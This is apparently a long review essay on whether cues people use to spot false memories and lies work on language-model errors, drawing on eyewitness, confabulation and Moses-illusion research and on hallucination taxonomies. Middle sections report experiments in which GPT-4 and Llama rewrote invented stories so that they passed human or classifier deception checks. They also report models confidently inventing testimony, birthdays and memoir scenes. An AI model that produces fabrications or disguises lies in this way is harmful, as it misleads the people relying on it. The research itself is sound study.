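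Length is also an unreliable cue. Misled witnesses in Schooler's road-sign experiments wrote more than the others, but liars often write less than truth-tellers, so a reader who took length as a sign of falsehood would judge liars poorly.

Police and courts take consistency seriously as a cue to accuracy. In *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015) tested how well detectives understand this cue. They had 84 German police students watch a two-minute film of a theft and describe it twice, a week apart. Then 81 Dutch detectives, with almost 20 years' experience on average, watched the film and estimated how accurate the students had been.

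| Details in the second interview | Correct | Detectives' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated from the first interview | 92% | 55% |
| New | 86% | 29% |
| Contradicting the first interview | 40% | 25% |

The detectives treated new details as about as suspect as contradictions, although new details were nearly as accurate as repeated ones. The number of new details a witness added was unrelated to overall accuracy (r = −.03), but witnesses who contradicted themselves more were less accurate both overall (r = −.50) and in the rest of what they said (r = −.32).

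### What produces the same features in a model

All of these cues depend on what a person saw, how sure they feel, or what they fear someone will check. A model can produce the same features for other reasons.

| Cue | Why it arises in people | What produces it in model text | Does it still separate true from false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory detail | Perceiving an event leaves colours, sounds and positions in memory. | Such words are common in the stories a model learned from, and users often ask for vivid writing. | Probably not by itself. A model can describe an invented scene as vividly as a real one. |
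| Hedging | The speaker feels unsure of the memory. | Wording learned from other text, further training, and instructions about tone. | Only if the model hedges more often when it is more likely to be wrong. |
| Length | Misled witnesses make up for a missing image, while liars often keep their stories short. | The user's request, the model's usual style, and sometimes the lack of a clearly probable answer. | Perhaps a little, in short factual answers. |
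| Consistency | Repeated accounts draw on the same memory. | Within a conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. Separate conversations start afresh. | Contradictions still show that something is wrong. Agreement shows much less. |
| Checkable particulars | Truth-tellers can supply them, and liars avoid them for fear of exposure. | Names, dates and references are probable in many kinds of text, whether or not the model has the right ones. | Their presence is a poor guide, but a reader can still check them. |

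Checkable details are the cue whose meaning changes most when the writer is a model. When a suspect names a café and the time on the receipt, offering those details is itself some evidence of honesty, because a liar would risk being caught. A model takes no such risk. The testimony that ChatGPT invented for Stephen Aarons apparently described the gunman's trousers and shirt. Those details made the summary look well founded, although anyone with the transcript could easily have used them to refute it.

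Developers could restore hedging more easily than the other cues, by training models to express doubt when they are likely to be wrong. But they have had reasons not to. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. DeepSeek-V3 did not hedge when it gave the birthdays it had invented.

Some evidence suggests that length is still a cue to invention in model text. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) reports that four models were more uncertain when their answers were longer. When a model was uncertain, no informative first word stood out as probable, so it tended to begin with something safe, such as repeating the question, and then had to keep going. This resembles the wordy descriptions that misled witnesses wrote of a sign they could not picture. But the study measured uncertainty rather than error, the models are now old, and the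 effect appeared in very short answers. Readers would find it hard to notice in a chatbot's report whose length the user had chosen.

Contradiction across separate conversations is a more promising cue. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different answers when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, so even a reader who knew nothing about him could tell that at least two were wrong. Repeating a question can expose an error when a model has several wrong answers of similar probability, but if one wrong answer is much more probable than the rest, the model will usually repeat it. Three matching answers from a model are therefore weaker evidence than matching accounts from three witnesses, who have separate memories.

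### False stories in a model's words

Two studies by overlapping teams tested how cues to human invention change when a model rewrites the text. Both used stories from Hippocorpus, a collection in which some people described a real event from their recent past and others invented a story from a short summary of such an event.

*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) tested whether people could tell real stories from invented ones. People who rated how truthful the original stories were could not (d = −0.07), while people who rated only how detailed they were did a little better (d = 0.30). The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo rewrite the invented stories to appear truthful. After the rewriting, people rated the invented stories as more truthful than the real ones (d = −0.25). Detail ratings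 were still higher for the real stories (d = 0.21), but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the rewriting made judging by detail ineffective. That conclusion is too strong, because 0.21 is not far below 0.30 and the uncertainty around each figure is much larger than the gap between them.

Their second study is more convincing. They told a newer model, GPT-4o, that readers would take detail as a sign of truth, and the difference vanished (d = −0.04). When they asked the same model to fool a simple word-counting program instead, human ratings of detail worked as well as before (d = 0.36). In this study, then, a model's rewriting destroyed the cue only when the model was told to imitate it. An ordinary user doesn't give such instructions, although someone who asks for a vivid and specific answer comes close.

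Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared how well people and Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, could rewrite stories to change a classifier's label without changing the meaning. They had trained the classifier, a program that labels stories as truthful or deceptive, on Hippocorpus, and it was right 78% of the time. They chose stories that it had classified correctly and with high confidence. People and Llama had up to ten tries per story and were given the classifier's confidence after each one.

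The model made invented stories pass as true in 90.6% of cases, and people did so in 52.7%. When the task was to make true stories look invented, people succeeded in 52.2% of cases and the model in 4.2%. The researchers compared the changes each had made using several measures, including a reality-monitoring score that subtracts words about thinking from words about perceiving. People raised the score when they wanted a story to look true and lowered it when they wanted it to look invented, in line with reality-monitoring theory. The model raised it by about the same amount in both tasks.

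When the model was asked only to paraphrase the stories, with no mention of truth or deception, the classifier relabeled 35.4% of the invented stories as truthful after a single try. It relabeled only 0.8% of the true stories as deceptive. Some of the first figure may be chance, because stories that the classifier had judged with unusual confidence would tend to get less extreme scores after any change. But instructions to deceive raised the model's first-try success rate to 53.8%, so the rewriting itself had some effect.

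The study supports the mechanism behind the view, since Llama's prose had the features of a perceived event whether or not the event was real, even when the instructions called for the reverse. It doesn't show that human readers would be fooled. The judge was a single program, and Pfründer and colleagues accept that the rewriting may have exploited the program's quirks rather than real signs of invention. The stories also weren't a model's own errors, since people had invented them and the model only changed the words.

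These experiments also differ from ordinary chatbot use in a way that could matter a lot. Kleinberg and colleagues had the model rewrite only the invented stories and left the true ones in the writers' own words, spelling mistakes included. Readers may have preferred the rewritten stories because they were better written. A chatbot writes its true and false sentences in the same style, so polish would raise belief in both and leave d′ unchanged. The study's negative result therefore applies more to people who use a model to improve their lies than to models that make mistakes.

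### A year of invented memories

Some model text imitates human memory. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined a book of 366 daily entries about her own life, which OpenAI's models had drafted in the first person in 2025. The models received a template, two sample days and a quotation for each day, but not her records. An AI auditor later compared the main scene in each entry with two memoirs, a large collection of her other writing and talks, and several smaller sources.

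It could confirm the scene in only 12 entries. Another 227 put real people or places from her life in a scene with no evidence for it, which Renze calls "grounded drift". A further 108 had no connection to the record. The remaining 19, or 5.2%, contradicted it, for instance by giving her a history of ocean sailing or children she does not have.

Although 96.7% of the scenes were unconfirmed, only 5.2% were certainly false, because a scene that nobody wrote down may still have happened. But the models had no information about Renze's past beyond the samples and their training, so a true private scene would almost certainly be a coincidence. The book covers one life, and Renze wrote both the book and the study. Language models assigned the labels, except on four points that Renze settled herself. Other models rechecked samples of 60 days and agreed at least 95% of the time on whether a scene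 was confirmed, but they often disagreed about the kind of failure. Outside review caught an error in an earlier draft of the paper's statement on its use of AI, which had described the labels as entirely human work.

Newer models did no better under the same conditions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each rewrote 60 of the days, and the raters confirmed none of the 120 scenes. When GPT-5.4 received relevant extracts from Renze's records, with instructions to use only what they supported, the raters confirmed 10 out of 60 scenes.

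Grounded drift is a problem for anyone who judges an account by its specific details. In a human story, a real employer and a real city suggest that the speaker was there. Here they came from a sample page or from training data, and the models built an episode around them. Renze's audit shows how easily a model produces the features of a memory without having one. It can't show that the cues had lost their validity or that people would be fooled, because she neither asked readers to judge the entries nor compared sensory detail in confirmed and unconfirmed ones.

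### How much readers stand to lose

If the view is entirely right, the cues have no validity in model text. In the road-sign experiment, a reader who rejected every description without sensory detail would have caught 81% of the suggested ones and wrongly rejected 59% of the real ones, a d′ of 0.65. If a model put sensory detail into nine out of ten accounts, true and false alike, the same rule would reject 10% of the true accounts and 10% of the false ones, and d′ would be zero.

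If cues to human invention fail on model text, most people would lose little, because they had little skill in the first place. Schooler's untrained judges had a d′ of 0.48. For a judge with no bias towards either answer, a drop to zero would lower the catch rate from about 60% to 50%. For one who wrongly rejects only one true statement in ten, the catch rate would fall from 21% to 10%. The loss would be much larger for someone who has learned to use a good cue, like the interviewers with a d′ of 1.78. The view therefore matters most for training. Lessons in spotting human invention might not help people who check model text, and could make them worse at it if they learned to trust detail.

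Even with people, such lessons have had modest results. *I Told You So!*, a study from January 2026, found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were somewhat better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies. The cues may also be weaker than the early experiments suggested. For *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) collected German and English arguments from people writing either for or against what they believed. The usual linguistic signs of deception had almost no relation to whether a writer was sincere. In other collections of English text, some signs did work, but only weakly, and the signs that worked differed between collections.

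Most chatbot output resembles those arguments more than it resembles a witness statement. Reality monitoring concerns reports of events that someone experienced, and Verschuere and colleagues claim success for the detail rule only where truth-tellers are able and willing to describe a past event. A drug dose, a summary of a contract or an explanation of a tax rule is not a report of that kind, whoever writes it. A pharmacist who states the wrong dose doesn't give less sensory detail than one who states the right dose. There is little reason to think these cues ever worked on text like this, so it is misleading to say that they have stopped working.

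It is also hard to tell this view apart from the view that people miss AI errors as they miss false memories. This view predicts a d′ of roughly zero for model errors, and the false-memory view predicts 0.2 to 0.5. For judges with no bias toward either answer, a d′ of 0.3 means being right 56% of the time instead of 50%, and an experiment would need around 550 independent verdicts to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A better experiment would present true and false accounts of the same events, some by people and some by a model, and give half of the judges Schooler's hints. If this view is right, the hints should help with the human accounts but not with the model's. Kleinberg and colleagues came closest to this experiment, and their detail rule failed only on model text written to defeat it.

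Some signs of error probably survive in model text, but they are different in kind from vivid or hesitant phrasing. A reader would see the contradictory birthdays only by asking again. In Renze's book, nearly all of the 12 confirmed scenes were facts about her public career or stories she had told in public for years, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee. A reader could therefore trust the public facts more than the private scenes, but would have to know which parts of her life were on record.

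## The view that catching errors depends on knowledge and checking

A doctor whose patient confabulates, much like a reader of Renze's book, usually has to check the stories against something outside them. According to the last of the three views, people catch AI errors in the same way, when a false statement conflicts with something they know or when they look it up. How the statement sounds matters little. Here too, the predictions about AI are inferences from studies of people.

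### How clinicians recognise confabulation

*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) argues that nobody can tell most confabulations from true memories without knowing about the patient's life. One example is MG, a patient waiting for a CT scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital that day with a friend, whose neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for the scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

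They also quote two women's answers when a doctor asked how their illness began. CA said that she had a sore throat and couldn't swallow or go to school, so her mother called the doctor. CD said that she woke up with a strong headache, started vomiting and couldn't keep her eyes open. Neither answer sounds false. But CA was 67 and had Korsakoff's syndrome, while CD was 33 and was correctly describing the start of her meningitis. The doctor could see that CA was too old to be a schoolgirl, but someone who read only her words would need to know her age to catch the error.

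In studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte cite, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre enough that a stranger would reject them. Most of the others were habits or repeated events that the patient mistook for one particular occasion.

*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes A.R., a 77-year-old woman whose husband reported that she had begun to talk about journeys she had never made. When doctors asked about them, she gave plausible explanations, even for the lack of photographs. Most of her memory and reasoning test results were normal.

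The Confabulation Battery, an interview developed by Dalla Barba, uses such outside evidence systematically. In *Relationships Between Confabulations and Mental Time Travel in Alzheimer's Disease*, 27 patients answered 40 questions about facts from their lives, events they had experienced, general knowledge, and things that don't exist, such as the king of Italy. Interviewers told them to say "I don't know" unless they were sure. The researchers then compared the answers with information from relatives and caregivers, and counted small discrepancies as errors and large ones as confabulations. Patients confabulated on an average of 18.9 of the 40 questions. Relatives can misremember, though, and someone has to decide which discrepancies are large.

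Examiners can check answers to the questions about Princess Lolita and the king of Italy without asking a relative. They can also ask about personal events for which "I don't know" is the normal reply. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who confabulated unusually often on such questions. Examiners can use these questions to learn that someone tends to invent answers, but not to tell which of his other answers he invented.

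Some clinicians prefer to ask the patient's daily caregivers. The review *Identification and Evaluation of Neuropsychological Tools* reports that a scale based on caregivers' observations distinguished patients with Korsakoff's syndrome from a group presumed not to confabulate better than the Confabulation Battery did. But the caregivers knew the diagnoses, which may have influenced their ratings.

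### Checking the source and checking the content

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that ordinary listeners also guard against being misinformed. Listeners consider whether the speaker is competent and honest, and they compare what the speaker says with what they already believe. Understanding a statement brings related beliefs to mind, so a listener can sometimes notice a contradiction with little extra effort.

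Sperber and colleagues compare trusting what others say to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also keep track of where the strangers are going, mostly without being aware of it. Sperber and colleagues use the comparison to argue against the idea that people believe by default, because people would already have to be vigilant to recognise when to doubt.

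The best-known evidence for automatic belief comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. He and his colleagues showed people sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were busy with another task during the signal later tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

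Whether Sperber or Levine is right makes little difference for AI errors, because on either account, a reader who knows nothing that conflicts with an error has no reason to question its content.

Checking the source is of limited use with a chatbot. Sperber and colleagues consider dishonesty the main risk in human testimony, because other people are mistaken no more often than we are. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, adds that listeners' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. A reader's vigilance doesn't make a model more accurate during a conversation. A general judgment of the chatbot also applies equally to its true and false sentences, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. In signal detection terms, trust in the source moves the reader's threshold for accepting a claim without changing d′, unless the reader knows which subjects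 the chatbot tends to get wrong.

### Moses and the Ark

People who know the right answer can still miss a wrong one. In 1981 the psychologists T. D. Erickson and M. E. Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people say two, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. This is the Moses illusion, in which readers miss a false detail that closely resembles the one they know is correct. Psychologists call the wider failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect".

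*Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes the original experiments. Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Participants still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, despite knowing the correct details. The figure is rough, because only four questions were distorted, as Büttner (2002) notes in *Moses and the Ark*. In a second experiment, Erickson and Mattson put the wrong name at the start of a statement and asked whether the statement was true. The rate fell to 26.5%. In a third, they tried different names, and nobody accepted one unrelated to the story, such as Nixon.

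Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 Americans 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. Each question included the option that it could not be answered in that form. Participants later had to supply the correct details themselves, such as the name of the biblical figure who took the animals on the Ark. They fell for 54% of the distorted questions overall and 52% of those for which they supplied the correct detail, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

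Participants in the Moses experiment rejected an average of 6.46 of the 20 distorted questions and 0.46 of the 20 ordinary ones. Their catch rate was about 32% and their false-alarm rate about 2%, so d′ = z(32.3%) − z(2.3%) = −0.46 + 2.00, or about 1.5. Shaw's judges of true and false memories had a d′ of at most 0.47. The Moses participants missed most of the errors because they were very reluctant to reject a question, with a threshold of +1.23 compared with Ben's +0.38. With the same d′ and no bias toward accepting or rejecting questions, they would have caught 78% of the distorted questions and wrongly rejected 22% of the ordinary ones.

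### Why a near miss gets through

*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) summarises evidence from Reder and Kusbit (1991) against several explanations for why people miss errors in questions. Participants were faster and more accurate when told to ignore errors than when told to point them out, which counts against the idea that people notice errors and politely ignore them. They spent at least as long reading the wrong word when they missed the error as when they caught it, which counts against the idea that they skip over the word. Studying the facts beforehand helped them answer ordinary questions but did not help them notice distorted ones, which suggests that failing to recall the right fact is not the cause either.

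The remaining explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a question with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. In the Old Testament, God gives commands involving water to both Moses and Noah, so Moses fits well enough, but Nixon does not.

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, varied how closely the substitute matched the correct name. In their third experiment, 200 people saw either a close substitute, such as Moses, or a more distant one, such as Goliath. With unlimited time, they caught 30.1% of the close substitutes and 47.2% of the distant ones. When they had only five seconds and had to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, they caught 13.5% and 28.9%. People did better with unlimited time and no memory task, but they still missed more than half of even the distant substitutes.

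People can also miss an error because it fits the situation. Büttner summarises experiments by Barton and Sanford (1993), who asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Everyone knows that survivors are not buried, but burial fits people's idea of a plane crash. Depending on the wording, between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem when the crash involved a plane, compared with between 73% and 93% when it involved a bicycle. When the question asked about the "surviving dead", only 23% noticed anything wrong.

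Drawing attention to the critical word has mixed effects. Kamas and colleagues had 27 students study the correct facts before answering. The students fell for 24% of the distorted questions when the critical word, such as "NOAH", had been capitalized in the fact they studied, and for 33% when another word, such as "TWO", had been. But capitalizing the critical word also made them reject more ordinary questions, and their ability to tell distorted questions from ordinary ones did not differ significantly. Some later experiments in the series were more encouraging. According to Büttner's summary, people caught 59% of the errors after a question that brought out a difference between the right and wrong terms, and 47% after an irrelevant question.

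### Easy reading and repetition

People also judge statements by how familiar they feel. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) reviews experiments in which people more often believed statements they had seen before or that were easy to read. "Orsono is a city in Chile" seemed truer in a colour that stood out from the background. "Woes unite foes" seemed truer than a version with the same meaning that didn't rhyme. Song and Schwarz suggest that a familiar statement feels as if many people believe it, and that readers examine it less closely.

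In their first experiment, 15 of 17 students answered "two" to the Moses question when the print was easy to read, compared with 8 of 15 when it was hard to read. But hard print also reduced the share of correct answers to an ordinary question about Switzerland from 88% to 53%. The students seem to have become less willing to trust their first thought, whether it was right or wrong.

This result is tentative because the groups were small and a closely related finding has not held up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled data from the original experiment and 16 attempts to repeat it, and found that hard-to-read print did not help people solve counterintuitive problems. *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists another failed replication, which used logic puzzles. Neither used Moses questions, but both tested whether hard-to-read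 print makes people think more carefully.

If easy reading does make statements seem truer, writing style matters more than this view implies. But clear writing, like polish, should affect a chatbot's true and false sentences equally and leave d′ unchanged. Repetition could have a worse effect, because a chatbot that states a false figure and then repeats it in a summary makes that particular figure more familiar.

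### What the view predicts for AI errors

On this view, people should catch large errors and miss small ones. A reader who knows that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 will probably notice if a chatbot gives the year as 1589, but may read past 1988. Invented details should be even harder to catch. Only someone who had attended the trial or read the transcript could know whether a witness in Stephen Aarons's case had mentioned a white shirt. Few readers know Adam Kalai's birthday, so a wrong date would not contradict anything most of them remember.

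A simple calculation shows how knowledge and checking combine. Let *k* be the share of readers who know the relevant fact, *u* the share of those who use it when they read the error, and *l* the share who look the statement up whether or not they have noticed anything. If looking it up always settles the matter and nobody guesses, then

catch rate = *l* + (1 − *l*) × *k* × *u*

Suppose that 80% of readers know a fact, 40% of those who know it use it, and 10% of all readers look it up. They catch 39% of near misses. If a model invents a detail that nobody knows about, only the 10% who look it up catch the error. Teaching everyone the fact would raise the catch rate for near misses to 46%. Getting 20% of readers to look things up would also raise it to 46%, and would double the catch rate for invented details. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why knowledge can't replace checking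 when a model invents something.

Expertise should help people catch errors in their own field, but not all of them. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested graduate students in biology and history on questions from both subjects. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, though they were searching for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own subject, but they still missed some, even when the errors were in bold and underlined. By the same reasoning, a cardiologist should be better than most people at spotting a wrong dose of a heart drug, but no better at spotting an invented court case.

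The false-memory view predicts little benefit from expertise. The two views also make different predictions about d′. If catching errors depends on knowledge, d′ should be high for gross errors and near zero for invented details that readers don't look up, so an average across both kinds of error would not describe either one accurately.

Accurate models may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people noticed distorted questions more often when such questions were common. People who missed an error were also more likely to give it later as an answer to a general knowledge question, even if they had known the right answer beforehand. Someone who overlooks a chatbot's mistake may therefore be less likely to catch it the next time.

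### Whether confabulation research still matters

Clinicians have studied patients who confabulate for more than a century, and they still rely on outside evidence, such as what the family tells them. This is the obvious reply to the objection that research on confabulation is irrelevant if catching errors depends entirely on such evidence. The objection rests on the fact that nobody needs a theory of memory to look up a date.

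That reply is a better defense of clinical practice than of clinical theory. A daughter who knows that her father retired years ago can correct his story about today's meeting, whatever has gone wrong in his brain. But clinical research also helps explain which false stories a stranger will fail to notice. Most of them describe ordinary events from the patient's life but place them at the wrong time, and they contradict nothing the stranger knows. A reader faces a similar problem when a model attributes a real judge's ruling to the wrong case. The comparison is about what the reader can check, so the model's error need not have the same cause as the patient's.

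### Knowledge that goes unused

A harder objection is that checking takes effort, so people often fail to use what they know or have in front of them, as Aarons did with the transcript. Sperber and colleagues accept that vigilance takes effort, and expect people to put little into it when a statement doesn't matter to them. Search tools make checking easier, but a reader still has to decide which sentences to look up.

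Lack of effort only partly explains why people miss errors. In another of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, with 315 students in Germany, some students could earn up to €12 by answering correctly and lost money for wrong answers. These students rejected 45% of the distorted questions, compared with 40% for students who received no bonus, and both groups wrongly rejected about 11% of the ordinary ones. The difference in d′ was small, about 1.1 with the bonus and 1.0 without it. A reader who sees nothing wrong with a sentence may not know what to check more carefully.

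The reader's purpose may matter more. According to Büttner's summary, participants in an experiment by Kamas and colleagues noticed 62% of distorted questions when their only task was to look for errors, and 40% when they also had to answer the questions. Part of that gap is probably because participants were more willing to say something was wrong when they were only looking for errors. Most people who consult a chatbot are in the second situation, because they want an answer.

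People who miss an error may still sense that something is wrong. In Beucler and colleagues' first experiment, people who missed an error under time pressure were 72% confident in their answer on average, compared with 90% for correct answers to ordinary questions. Some of the difference may come from people who were unsure of the facts anyway. If the rest is a reaction to the error, readers could treat a slight loss of confidence as a reason to look something up, but few people check an answer they are 72% sure of.

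## Whether model errors are confabulations

Patients who confabulate give false accounts of their own lives. A language model has no life to misremember, so its false answers may have little in common with these accounts beyond sounding plausible. If the two kinds of error arise in much the same way, findings about how people miss confabulations are more likely to apply to model errors. The view that cues to human invention fail on model text assumes that the errors arise differently. Their origin hardly matters if catching them depends on knowledge and checking, but a reader who checks an answer by asking the model again needs to know whether a wrong answer is likely to change.

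### The case for the word

Smith, Greaves and Panch object to the term "hallucination" in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023) because it suggests that a model perceives something. They prefer "confabulation", meaning incorrect details that the speaker doesn't recognise as incorrect. These details are shaped by knowledge, expectations and context in people, and by patterns in the training text and the wording of the question in a model. They concede that fewer people know the word "confabulation".

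They also compare a language model to a patient with damage to the right side of the brain, who relies on the left hemisphere and remains fluent but overconfident. A human who checks the model's work serves as the missing right hemisphere. The comparison is loose because the best-tested account of confabulation concerns the orbitofrontal cortex rather than one side of the brain. It also assumes that the checker will notice the errors.

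Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, add that "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental illness than "hallucination", and that healthy people confabulate too. They see confabulation as an impulse to turn incomplete information into a coherent story. If models share this impulse, their false replies should read more like stories than their true ones. To test this, they used a program trained to recognise stories to score how story-like replies from three collections of dialogue were, from 0 to 1.

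Replies labelled as hallucinations had higher average scores in all three collections, at 0.62 against 0.52 in the first, 0.66 against 0.56 in the second and 0.66 against 0.64 in the third. But people wrote the replies in the first collection, and the second mixes human replies with those of early models such as GPT-2. The third is the only one in which ChatGPT wrote all the false replies, and its gap is about 0.11 standard deviations. That is close to the median of 0.10 for supposed signs of lying, and too small to help a reader much.

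In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) make a more cautious case from psychiatry. They find that people and models both fill gaps with plausible material, and that the wording of a question influences both. Witnesses to a car crash may "remember" broken glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other. A model told to explain why vaccines cause autism is more likely to give false reasons than one asked a neutral question. They write that the likeness is mainly in observable behaviour, and that the underlying mechanisms are "fundamentally different".

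Many model errors are confabulations in the broad sense, which requires neither belief nor memory. Smith and colleagues define a confabulation in their summary as a false memory. Under that definition, a model that has no memories of events cannot confabulate.

### The case for "bullshit"

The philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks and two colleagues argued in 2024 that a better word than "confabulation" is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it. According to Hicks and colleagues, a chatbot cannot care either, and its makers designed it to produce convincing text. They call this "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to mislead anyone. In Glessmer's (2024) summary, they object to "confabulation" because it suggests that a model usually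 tries to be accurate and sometimes slips, when, in their view, it is making things up the whole time.

A model produces true and false sentences by the same procedure. People's true and false memories may also come from one process, since Loftus and her co-authors describe ordinary remembering as reconstruction. A clearer difference between models and people is that someone who is trying to remember usually wants to get it right.

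A model that is indifferent to truth may still contain something that distinguishes its true answers from its false ones, just as a student who bluffs through an exam may hesitate over the questions he can't answer. Only experiments can show whether a model's output varies more when it is wrong, and calling that output "bullshit" doesn't settle the question. The label also doesn't help readers decide which sentences to doubt. Readers who accept it might reject more of what a chatbot writes, true and false alike, which would shift their threshold without raising d′, their ability to tell true from false.

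Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit when they get facts wrong, and that none of these metaphors helps anyone understand the mistakes.

### How far the causes are alike

De Boer and colleagues attribute human confabulation to failures in judging where a memory came from, when something happened, or whether a recollection is plausible. A language model has no personal past to put in order, and its apparent memory gaps are limits of its training data or of what training stored. They also note that some theories propose a mental "editor" that checks each memory before a person speaks. A standard language model has no separate editor, although developers can add one, for instance by using a second model to criticise the first model's output.

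One part of the comparison can be tested directly. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models a reality-monitoring test adapted from research on people. Each model worked through pairs of words, copying the second word in some pairs and making one up in others. It then had to identify whether each second word had been supplied to it or it had made the word up itself.

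When asked immediately, the models recognised their own words every time, because the words were right there in the text. When asked after a block of pairs, they correctly attributed 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of their own, calling the other 62% external. This gives d′ = z(76%) − z(62%), or about 0.42 from unrounded figures. Their stated confidence no longer predicted whether they were right. People given similar word pairs also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw.

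This likeness is real, but it may have little to do with factual errors. A model that names the wrong drug target hasn't necessarily confused its own words with a user's. Poor reality monitoring doesn't fully explain human confabulation either. The result matters more in long conversations, where a model might treat a figure it invented earlier as one the user supplied.

On present evidence, shared causes are a weak reason to expect findings about human confabulation to apply to model errors. People could still miss both kinds of error for the same reason, because catching an error depends on what they can see and know. How an error behaves is therefore more useful than its cause for predicting whether people will catch it.

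### A test based on how the error behaves

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify a model's errors by what happens when someone asks the same question again. The 91 papers they examined with "hallucination" in the title did not share a definition. Of these, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, and the rest as text that departs from its source or contradicts itself. Kim and colleagues use "confident" to mean only that the answer expresses no doubt.

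Their test begins with a question that has a known answer. If the model gets it right at the first attempt, there is no error to classify. Otherwise the researchers ask again in other words that mean the same and contain no hints. They also vary the instructions, for example by asking for a short answer only, and the sampling settings, which control how far the program strays from the most probable next word. The label depends on all the answers together:

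- If any answer is right, the error is a semantic illusion.
- If no answer is right but at least one expresses doubt, it is expressed uncertainty.
- If every answer is wrong and none expresses doubt, it is a confabulation.

This scheme counts only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations. Its premise is that one right answer proves the model can produce the fact without being told it. If no wording of the question produces the fact, the model probably lacks it or can't retrieve it.

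Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give an example of how the test works in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They asked a model, "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that acts on a mutant form of the protein KRAS. The model sometimes gave the right mutation, G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, although the instructions were identical each time.

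Suppose the first answer is G12D, which is wrong; the correct answer is G12C. The tester rewords the question as "Which protein does sotorasib inhibit?", asks for a short answer only, and changes the sampling settings. If 29 of 30 further answers are G12D and one is G12C, the error counts as a semantic illusion. If all 30 are wrong but one is "I don't know", it counts as expressed uncertainty. If all 30 are wrong and none expresses doubt, it counts as a confabulation. If the first answer had been G12C, the question would not have counted as an error.

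The name "semantic illusion" comes from the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", which people answer wrongly even though they know the Ark was Noah's. De Boer and colleagues use the same question as an example of confabulation in models. By Kim's test, a model that answers "two" has a semantic illusion if it points out the mistake about Noah when the question is worded differently.

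Kim and colleagues applied the test to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using questions from two collections of factual trivia. They tested each question with 30 rewordings, three instructions and five sampling settings, for a total of 450 combinations. The labels settled after about ten rewordings. With that number, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. The researchers had filtered the questions, so these shares may not hold for ordinary use.

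A semantic illusion is usually closer to a stable error than its name suggests. In the typical case, Gemma answered only 17% of rewordings correctly and Llama 13%, or about five and four out of 30. A confabulation is consistently wrong, but the answer itself can change. Across sampling settings, Llama's answers were worded identically only 34% of the time, but the label stayed the same 85% of the time.

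The labels also depend on how many wordings the tester tries. If a new wording produces even one right answer, the error is relabelled from a confabulation to a semantic illusion, and no later answer can reverse that. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is inaccessible.

Under these definitions, the label can differ from what a reader saw. If the model answers the original question with "I don't know" but answers a reworded version correctly, the test counts a "semantic illusion", even though nobody received a false statement. The test can also label a confident falsehood "expressed uncertainty" because the model expressed doubt only in response to a wording the reader never tried.

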